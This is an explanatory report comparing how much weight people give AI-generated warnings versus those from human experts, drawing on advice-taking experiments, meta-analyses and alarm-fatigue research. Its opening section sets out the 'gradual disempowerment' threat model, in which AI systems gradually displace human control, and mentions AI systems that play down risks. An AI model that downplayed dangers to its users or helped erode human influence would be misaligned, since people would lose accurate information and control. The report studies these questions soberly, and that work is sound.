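# Whether Warnings from AI Systems Would Carry More or Less Weight than Warnings from Human Experts

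## What it means for a warning to carry weight

Most warnings of epidemics, wars, floods and other large dangers have come from human experts, such as epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and weather forecasters. AI systems that can read the data and write up their findings can now produce the same warnings. Suppose an AI system and a respected epidemiologist each warn a health ministry, in the same words and with the same evidence, that a new virus will probably overwhelm the country's hospitals this winter unless the ministry acts. Which warning would the minister be more likely to heed? The answer matters to any official who has to choose the sender or guess whether the ministry will respond.

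### The argument that honest AI would raise the alarm

That answer matters a great deal in one debate about the future of AI. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors described a slow loss of human control that they called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises their argument that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thinking, and that this need goes away as AI systems take over the work. In their account, competition pushes each firm and state to hand over a little more, and no AI system has to deceive anyone or seek power for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes their description of people at the end of the process as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

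An obvious reply is that honest AI systems would warn us. 80,000 Hours lists a version of this among the reasons not to worry, saying that if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced systems will help them through this one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives a fuller argument. Only some dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users or makers intend), those people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants to tell them that their present course ends in catastrophe. They will want such assistants, and they are few enough to strike a deal. Partly for this reason, the notes' guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from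 misaligned AI.

This reply requires an honest system and a leader who consults it, believes its answer, puts that answer ahead of other business and has some means of acting on it. The same notes include a best case for the other side, in which most people don't believe the warnings. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks. A minority keeps using truthful systems, but the majority denies that these are more truthful, takes the minority's warnings as an attack on its own status and ignores the rigorous studies that show which systems are more reliable.

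Duvenaud is more hopeful that people will believe AI systems. He expects people to notice the systems' biases and still find them the most trustworthy source available to almost everybody, much as they now treat Wikipedia. He is less hopeful that people will be able to act on what they learn. He grants a point he credits to Ryan Greenblatt and others, that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would at some stage start working on the problem for them. But several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to stop the race. Duvenaud is not certain of this, and says the crux for him is whether collective-action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he added that politicians will promise to protect jobs from AI and find that they have no workable way to slow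 automation. When Wiblin asked why people who own the AI systems would not simply keep the profits, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocrats on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, raises the same difficulty about proposals to measure human influence, asking what anyone would do next if the measurements turned up a problem.

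These are arguments and analogies, and nobody has yet tested the whole chain. But researchers can now study one link, which is how people treat a warning when they learn that an AI system produced it.

### Warnings, forecasts and advice

A warning is a statement that a harm is likely unless someone acts. A forecast gives the chance of an event without urging any action ("there is a 60% chance that the river will top its banks on Thursday"). Advice recommends an answer or an option to someone making a decision ("store the stock upstairs"). A warning does some of both, since it predicts a harm and urges the listener to prevent it.

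A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) recommends that American intelligence agencies keep three uses of the word "warning": as a mission, a communication and a mindset. Only warning as a communication matters here, and it needs a sender and a receiver. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue that researchers on conflict prevention should separate signs and indications from actual warnings. For example, a rising case count in a hospital database is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone tells the health minister what it means and what will happen if she does nothing.

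Warnings also carry a social burden that forecasts mostly lack. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* observes that a warning shifts some responsibility onto people who may never have asked for it, and that they may suspect the sender of trying to avoid later blame. When an AI system warns about AI, the suspicion becomes one of self-interest. This is one reason to be careful with the experimental evidence, nearly all of which concerns advice. Participants in advice experiments expect the advice, bear no blame for ignoring it and usually lose nothing by following it. A minister may receive a warning unexpectedly, face blame for ignoring it and lose something by following it.

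### Weight given, weight deserved, and action

People who ask whether an AI system's warning would "carry weight" may be asking any of three questions. The first is how much weight the warning gets, meaning how far listeners change their minds. The second is how much weight it deserves, meaning how far they should change their minds given how reliable the sender is. The third is whether anyone acts on it.

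The weight people give a warning can differ from the weight it deserves. Research on advice consistently finds this gap even when every adviser is human, because people favour their own opinion over good advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) describes this habit as egocentric discounting. People discount advice less when they see the adviser as more expert, but an adviser can seem more expert than their reliability justifies. If the public believed AI systems more readily than their record justified, AI warnings would get more weight than experts' warnings and deserve less. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) discusses a similar contrast between normative and analytical approaches to warnings.

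A listener can believe a warning and still give it low priority. In the introduction to the same book, Meyer and colleagues treat a warning about war as an attempt to persuade foreign policy-makers to pay more attention, change their attitudes and mobilise for prevention. A warning can fail because nobody notices it, nobody believes it or nobody acts on it. The minister has to believe that the danger is likely (belief), rank it above the other things on her desk (priority) and then spend money or political capital on it (action). A more credible sender helps mainly with belief. Priority depends on what else needs her attention, and action depends on whether there is something feasible to do.

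Writers on crisis prevention disagree about where warnings usually fail. Meyer and Otto complain that the literature blames too much on a lack of political will and treats the warning itself as unproblematic. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020) likewise argues that expert warners need to do better, as well as decision-makers. A World Economic Forum article (2021) on pandemic preparedness recommends presenting a solution with the problem, preferably a small and concrete one, because decision-makers are more willing to act on that. No experiment supports this practical advice, but any sender, human or machine, could follow it.

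### Four ways to measure weight

Researchers use four main measures, and they do not all capture the same thing.

The most common is the weight of advice. It comes from a simple procedure, which *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes: a participant gives a first answer, an adviser offers advice on the same scale, and the participant answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

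weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the minister first puts the chance of overwhelmed hospitals at 20%. The warning puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the warning and 1 if she had fully adopted its estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that it is better to measure how far someone moves than where they end up, because a person whose final answer is close to the advice may have changed their estimate a lot or may have started close to it.

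The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment in which 69 participants each made 32 forecasts, left out cases where the gap was under five units and set ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The average weight was then 0.44 for a human expert and 0.41 for a personal AI. But a statistical estimate, from the same experiment, of how participants combined their first forecast with the expert's put the expert's weight at 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. If the choice of method can shift the figure for one adviser by about 0.1, we can conclude very little from a gap of a few hundredths between a human in one study and an AI system in another. Setting negative ratios to 0 matters particularly for warnings. A minister who resented the message and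 lowered her estimate from 20% to 10% would have a weight of −0.25, but it would be recorded as 0, the same as for someone who had not moved at all.

A second measure is which adviser people choose when money is at stake. Participants earn a bonus for accuracy and must decide in advance whose forecast will count, for example an algorithm's or a person's. This makes them commit, but the choice is all or nothing, so it shows which source they prefer without showing how much either would change their judgement. Studies of advice-taking have found both algorithm aversion (choosing or following human judgement even though the algorithm does at least as well) and algorithm appreciation (giving the same advice more weight when it is labelled as an algorithm's), and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) calls the evidence mixed.

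The third measure is the change in people's beliefs after they read a message. Researchers ask people how likely or how serious they think a danger is, show them a text and ask again, ideally alongside a control group that reads something else. This works even for the many warnings that contain no number, but it can miss a change in how firmly people hold their view. *Right, No Matter Why* reports that people become more confident in their final decision after receiving advice, whether or not they took it. A minister who rejects a warning could therefore end up more confident in her decision than if nobody had warned her, even though her stated probability of the danger stays at 20%.

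The last measure is compliance, the share of cases in which people do what an alarm calls for. It is the only one that measures action directly. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment on compliance during real weather events. The experiment randomly assigned participants to receive either standard warnings, which described only the weather itself, such as the wind speed, or warnings that also described the likely effects. Adding the effects did not lead more people to change their behaviour, but a shorter interval between the warning and the event did. The researchers took this to suggest that fear of an imminent threat is an important motive. The experiment did not test dangers that take years to arrive, but if the pattern carried over to them, a warning of gradual disempowerment would start at a disadvantage no matter who sent it.

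### What a listener ought to do with a warning

None of the four measures shows whether the listener moved by the right amount. For that one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form fits on a line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the minister's 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A listener who follows the rule starts from what she already believed and then asks how often this sender would give the same warning if there were no danger. The sender's eminence matters only to the extent that it affects the answer.

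If an AI system issues this warning in 90% of the winters when the danger is real and in 15% of those when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so the minister should raise her estimate from 20% to 60%. A second system that also warns in 90% of the dangerous winters but in 45% of the harmless ones has a ratio of 2, and she should go to about 33%. If a third system warns every winter, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%. The minister settled on 30%, as if the ratio were about 1.7. Her weight of advice of 0.25 was thus far too low for the first system, roughly right for the second and too high for the third. Weight of advice alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is prejudiced against machines or has good sense.

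The ratio has to account for what the listener already knows. If the minister had based her 20% estimate on the same hospital data as the warning, the warning would add less than the figures above imply.

Whether she should act is a separate question. If precautions cost 25 million and would entirely prevent a loss of 100 million, then on expected cost alone they are worth taking once the probability of harm exceeds 25%, so her small move from 20% to 30% is enough. If they cost 70 million, she should decline them even if she fully accepts the warning's estimate of 60%. Whether a warning leads to action therefore depends on the cost of the precautions as well as on how much people believe the sender.

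Judging a particular warning can begin with the experiments on human and machine advice, which give a first estimate of how an AI system's name affects a warning's weight when the listener knows little else about the sender. The sender's past errors, false alarms and forecasting record then shift that estimate, as does the strength of the argument, which might persuade people with no name attached. If an AI system is warning about AI, the listener also has to discount for self-interest, and the warnings that industry insiders gave in 2026 provide a human comparison. The record on climate change and pandemics can then indicate whether the messenger was the reason warnings did not lead to action. The choice of who should deliver the warning, and what should back it, comes last, because a better messenger is of little use to a minister who already believes the warning and has no means of acting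 on it.

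## Setting a starting point from experiments on human and machine advice

The two best-known sets of experiments on machine advice are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people tended to favour a human forecaster, while *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that they favoured an algorithm. The reasons both results can hold are a good guide to how an audience will treat an AI system's warning.

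### After people have watched an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They had to forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then made a single choice about whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

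The model was the better choice for every group. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, against 0.16 for the participants' own. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But those who had seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen that its forecasts were more accurate than their own. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

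The size of the effect varied a good deal. Upper limits on it can be calculated from the published significance tests by comparing people who had watched both forecasters with people who had never watched the model. The share betting on the model fell by at most about 41 percentage points in the first study and 24 in the fourth, in which 354 people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much larger there, since people made nearly twice as much error as it did, and the share betting on it fell by at most about 13 points in one study and 16 in the other. Even among participants in the larger study who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 55% of those who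 had watched it bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

The remaining study showed all 206 participants both sets of forecasts and tested three rules for paying their bonuses. People still tended to avoid the model under all three rules. They avoided it most when the rule was lenient, apparently because an easier target made them more confident in themselves.

Participants' confidence ratings suggest why this happened. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Watching a person make larger mistakes reduced confidence in that person in only one of the four studies that tested it. People also began with expectations that were far too high. In the larger airline study, those with no practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right,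 but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got about 2. A model whose forecasts are useful but imperfect can therefore disappoint people.

### Before people have seen any mistakes

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no track record by which to judge the advice. In most of their six experiments, they measured how much weight people gave to it. Everyone within an experiment received the same number, and only its stated source differed. In the first three experiments, the number was an average of many people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm.

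| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight when labelled as human | Weight when labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's body weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Body weight again, with a university sample | 154 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
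| A follow-up visual estimate | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The algorithm label added between 0.10 and 0.16 each time. Only the follow-up told participants how the advice had been produced. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's drew on 314 people. This gave participants a good reason to move further towards the algorithm's advice, but they still moved only about a third of the way. In the university experiment, a third of the sample chose their adviser, and 75% of them chose the algorithm.

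These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labeled as human, by 0.14. People who plan public warnings may also overestimate how much an AI label weakens a warning.

In another of the experiments, which used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, 403 people chose whose estimate should decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

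The last experiment is the most relevant to officials. It compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups repeated the body-weight task and then gave probabilities for three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, less than the 0.30 or so that is usual in such experiments. This made their answers less accurate, and when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, they were less accurate than the online participants.

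The professionals also discounted the human advice, which for the three events came from forecasters in a large prediction tournament, so the result doesn't show that they dislike algorithms in particular. If a health minister behaves like these professionals, replacing the AI system with a panel of good human forecasters would gain little. The sample was only 70 people, though, and 67 of them were men. None of them received advice from a colleague they knew or a scientist with a reputation, so we can't infer much from the result about how they would treat a respected epidemiologist.

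### Why the two sets of results differ

The main difference is whether people had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Together, the two teams' evidence suggests that people start out willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing once they see it make mistakes. Repeated false alarms are particularly damaging to that willingness, and allowing for them requires evidence on the sender's actual record.

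People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or someone else's. Those who prefer their own judgement may be overconfident, with no special dislike of machines. The drop from 88% to 66% suggests that overconfidence accounts for part of what looks like aversion. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. A minister is less likely to accept the warning if her own staff have already concluded that the hospitals will cope, because she would have to give up her side's forecast.

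It is less clear whether people discount algorithmic advice on subjective tasks. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, yet their own participants favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when predicting romantic attraction. One possible explanation is that participants were predicting a stranger's taste, which has a right answer, rather than consulting their own. A warning that hospitals will run out of beds also has a right answer, but a warning that people will lose something valuable by handing decisions to machines depends partly on what the listener values, and listeners may give an AI system's judgement less weight on that.

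The human adviser's expertise matters most here. The human advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments were mostly anonymous participants, not the kind of experts who would warn a health ministry. Studies with expert advisers have instead pointed toward people giving more weight to human advice. In one experiment that both teams cite, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. That may be sensible, since a doctor could well be the better adviser, and it is hard to say how much weight a single expert deserves.

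Without any of these influences, people seem to have no strong preference. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has reported that people split almost evenly when they simply choose between a person and an algorithm. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), which he co-wrote, lists the wish for agency and control as one cause of aversion. This wish could make people resist any warning, from a human or a machine, that leaves them only one thing to do.

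### What the pooled results add

Several teams have combined hundreds of these comparisons in meta-analyses. They report results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Below, a negative d means people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

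The most useful of these reviews is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, which covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task calls for attention to an individual's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's setting on both points. People tended to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. The average effect in AI's favour was 0.27 where AI seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when both conditions hold and turn against it when either fails.

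A national forecast of hospital admissions doesn't require knowledge of anyone's personal circumstances, so how people respond to it should depend on whether they think AI forecasts epidemics better than epidemiologists do. If the same system warns a particular family to move an elderly relative out of a care home, the family may feel that the system has too little information about them, even if they think its forecasts are good.

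Other reviews report a single average, usually slightly negative. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research and found an average d of −0.21, which varied with the domain and with what the researchers called the AI. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) analysed 468 effects from 95 articles and also found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effects from more than 119,000 people, found that reluctance to accept AI was small and decreasing. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effects and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

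These averages are compatible with the 0.27 from the *Psychological Bulletin* review, because they mix favourable and unfavourable settings. Most of the evidence in them concerns shopping and customer service, which are very different from warnings, but they suggest a sensible order of magnitude. The standard deviation of the weight of advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments was typically about 0.35, so an effect of −0.21 would correspond to a loss of about 0.07 in weight, and an effect of 0.27 to a gain of about 0.09.

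### Chatbots against credentialed experts

Research from 2026 compares a chatbot with a credentialed human, which is a closer match to the minister's case. All of it measured ratings, so nobody calculated a weight of advice.

Researchers in Germany showed 1,059 people the same conversation about whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles is safe, telling half that the answers came from an AI chatbot and half that they came from a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy, at 5.64 out of 7 against 5.11 for the chatbot, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also rated the scientist's information as more credible, by a smaller margin of 5.38 to 4.96. The researchers had expected the chatbot to score higher because they thought people saw machines as unbiased. Instead, participants considered the scientist more objective, which statistically accounted for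 most of the scientist's advantage. In a separate study of 508 people, the same team found that adding a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain data sources did not meaningfully change how credible people found its answers.

The data for both sunscreen studies date from October 2023 and February 2024, when fewer people were used to chatbots. But an American experiment from July 2025 had a similar result. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 adults that some health advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice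 more credible. The gap was narrower when participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice, at 3.36 out of 4 for the nurse and about 3.2 for both AI systems.

One of the cases that Landrum and colleagues used resembles a warning: a patient has chest discomfort and asks whether to go to the emergency room. Some participants read advice to seek emergency care at once, which the researchers counted as intuitive. Others read that a heart attack was unlikely and the patient should treat acid reflux, which the researchers counted as counterintuitive. Participants found the counterintuitive advice less credible by 0.48 points, a larger gap than the one between the nurse and either AI system. So in this case people believed the warning more readily than the reassurance. This is encouraging for warnings that match what people already fear, but a warning about an unfamiliar danger may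 itself be counterintuitive. The nurse's advantage was about the same in this case as in a low-risk question about diet, so these results don't suggest that higher stakes make people trust AI less.

People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18, and they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. An AI system might therefore reach some people who have stopped listening to doctors, but the experiment did not test whether these people would do anything differently.

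In the third comparison, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), "expert" and "AI" refer to styles of writing. The researchers kept the facts, numbers and recommendations the same, but wrote the AI version in a neutral, analytical style and the expert version in a structured, principle-based style. When 285 American adults rated the advice on ten points, the expert version scored higher on nine of them, by between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations. One group of raters saw correct labels, another saw no labels and a third saw false ones.

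Raters who saw no labels still rated the expert style higher on eight of the ten points, and correct labels added little. Most of the apparent preference for experts was therefore a preference for how the expert version was written. False labels had some effect, as the AI-style text scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on overall quality with an expert's label than with none, although Kapadia and colleagues treat that comparison as descriptive. The two styles scored about equally on only one point, how well they acknowledged risks, which is an important part of any warning.

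In a survey of 142 people, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly separated the text from the label for health information. Participants trusted text written by a language model more than text written by human professionals, but they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. An AI system could therefore write a warning that people would trust more than a human expert's, but lose part of that advantage when the warning is labelled as AI. AI labels on persuasive messages raise the same problem, so the argument needs to be examined separately from the label.

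### Starting estimates for three audiences

The estimates below combine experiments that used different measures, so they are rough.

For the lay public, the comparison depends heavily on which human would otherwise give the warning. If that person is a recognised expert, the AI system's warning should carry slightly less weight. The gap was 0.03 in the small forecasting experiment described earlier, and the average from the consumer research implies about 0.07. The sunscreen ratings imply up to about 0.17 if weight falls as much as the ratings do, which it may not. A gap of 0.07 is a reasonable starting point. Suppose a citizen puts the chance of overwhelmed hospitals at 20% and hears a warning that puts it at 60%. If the warning comes from an epidemiologist and has a weight of 0.40, the citizen moves to 36%. If the same warning comes from an AI system and has a weight of 0.33, the citizen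 moves to about 33%. This difference of about three percentage points often won't change what the citizen does.

A warning from the AI system should carry more weight than one from a stranger or a panel of ordinary people. The averages in the table above are about 0.27 for the human label and 0.41 for the algorithm label. The same citizen would move to about 31% after a warning from the panel and 36% after one from the AI system. This estimate assumes that the citizen hasn't yet seen the system make mistakes.

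Professionals with their own expertise are likely to give less weight to anyone's advice. The national security sample supports a weight below 0.30 for either sender. At a working value of 0.20, the minister would move from 20% to 28%, whether the warning came from an AI system or a panel of unfamiliar forecasters. For a named expert whom the officials already respect, one can only borrow the figure for lay people and assume that the expert does slightly better. With this audience, it is probably more useful to get any outside advice taken seriously than to worry about whether it is labelled as AI or human.

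The third audience is people choosing for themselves whether to follow the AI system or their own judgement. About two-thirds can be expected to defer to it on a factual question if they have never seen it fail. Fewer than half can be expected to do so once they have seen it make mistakes, because most participants in that position in the 2015 studies chose the human. The estimate should also be lower when the decision depends on personal circumstances, as with a warning to leave home or stop taking a medicine, because people may think the system has missed something about them.

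### Carrying the estimates over to rare, large harms

No experiment described above tested a warning of a rare catastrophe, and the differences do not all favour the same sender.

Participants in the 2015 studies learned the right answer within seconds. People who hear a warning about a pandemic or a war may wait years to find out whether it was right, and if they take precautions they may never know. Logg and colleagues make this point about climate change and conflicts between nations, and argue that decisions without feedback are common enough to deserve separate study. On this view, the 2019 work, which is more favorable to AI, is the better guide to how people would respond to a first warning of a rare harm. But almost everyone who uses a chatbot has seen it get something wrong. Nobody has shown whether seeing a chatbot make up a book title or give a bad recipe makes people doubt its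 warning about a virus.

Participants also mostly estimated ordinary quantities such as body weights and chart positions, while a warning of catastrophe is often meant to make people take a small probability more seriously. If someone moves from 1% to 4% after hearing a warning of 10%, the weight of advice is 0.33, the same as for the citizen above. But that person now thinks the danger is four times as likely as before, while the citizen thinks it is less than twice as likely. It is unclear whether people who move a third of the way toward advice about a stranger's body weight would do the same for probabilities near zero, where many may take both 1% and 4% to mean "it won't happen".

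The penalty for AI is probably smaller in realistic conditions. Zehnle and colleagues report that the effects shrink as studies become closer to real conditions, and the reluctance to accept AI also seems to be declining over time. This is a reason to move the lay estimate of 0.07 slightly towards zero. But the evidence comes from consumers, who seldom have to decide whether to spend 25 million on precautions on a chatbot's advice.

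The direction of these estimates is therefore more reliable than their size. If a decision depends on whether the gap between an AI system and an expert is 0.03 or 0.17, existing experiments cannot settle it. An organisation with a few weeks to spare can run its own test by showing the actual warning to people from the intended audience and randomly varying the named source. It would need about 360 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.21 standard deviations. That is feasible for a warning to the public, but not for one to health ministers, because there are too few of them.

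## Allowing for past errors, false alarms and forecasting records

The starting estimates apply to listeners who know little about the sender's record. After a few warnings, listeners begin to judge the sender by how those warnings turned out. This puts anyone who warns about rare events at a disadvantage, because most such warnings will be wrong even when they come from a very good source.

### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false alarms

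Suppose an AI system screens reports of new disease clusters for the health ministry, and 1% of clusters would overwhelm hospitals if nobody acted. The system issues warnings for 90% of these dangerous clusters and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 clusters, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are right.

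This share is the system's positive predictive value. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) explains that it depends on how common the danger is and on the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio here is 90/5, or 18, three times that of the best system in the earlier example about hospitals in winter. But the minister's prior probability is 1% here, compared with 20% in that example. Alarm designers know this problem. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

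Catching more of the dangerous clusters would barely raise the share of warnings that are right. If the system caught all 100, that share would be about 17%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a stricter system issued warnings for 1% of harmless clusters and 70% of dangerous ones, 41% of its warnings would be right, but it would miss 30 dangerous clusters instead of 10.

A warning that is right 15% of the time can still be worth heeding. If precautions cost 10 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million, the ministry should take them after every warning, and should expect to waste the money about 85% of the time. This policy is hard to keep up. If the warnings are independent, there is a 44% chance that the first five will all be false alarms, so a minister who gives up after five false alarms in a row could easily do so before the system has been right once.

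### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes between complying with an alarm when it sounds and relying on it by turning to other things while it is silent. The minister relies on the system if she hears no warning and moves her analysts to other work. In principle, false alarms should reduce only her compliance, and misses (dangers the system failed to flag) should reduce only her reliance.

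*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

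The misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures paid more attention to the gauge and tracked the target less well, but when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students who had false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first, while students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group also tracked the target less well than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, although their alarm had never missed a failure. Each group had only about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

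Wiczorek and her co-authors found the same asymmetry with 60 students and an aid that made both kinds of error. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue, which meant "threat", or a green cue, which meant "no threat". They relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right but not when only 75% were, even though 90% of the green cues were right in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

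If ministry staff respond the same way, false alarms will reduce their trust in an AI system more than misses will. When the cluster-screening system gives no warning, it is right 99.9% of the time, which ought to free analysts for other work. But its warnings are right far less than 75% of the time, the rate at which the students stopped trusting the green cues, so the analysts may keep checking everything themselves.

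In some experiments, false alarms reduce compliance less clearly. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates even though false alarm rates differed. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students only partly adjusted to the warnings' validity and kept responding to invalid ones throughout. False alarms therefore seem to weaken people's response without necessarily ending it.

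### Alarms that hospital staff override

Some hospital alarms have about the same predictive value as the cluster-screening system. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, so about 11% were right. The study did not measure how staff responded, but it recounts a death in 2010 after repeated alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to frequent alarms, had contributed to the death.

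Research on prescribing software directly measures how doctors respond to warnings. The software alerts a doctor to a problem such as an allergy or an excessive dose, and the doctor can accept or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

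Many of these overrides were good decisions. In the studies that had pharmacists or doctors review them, the reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant, although its researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that doctors overlook true alerts as well. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. By that judgment, doctors wrongly overrode more than half of all the alerts in the study.

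Doctors seem to take the stakes into account. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in an emergency department that issued 102,887 alerts overrode 69% of those for the least ill patients and still overrode 57% of those for the most severely ill.

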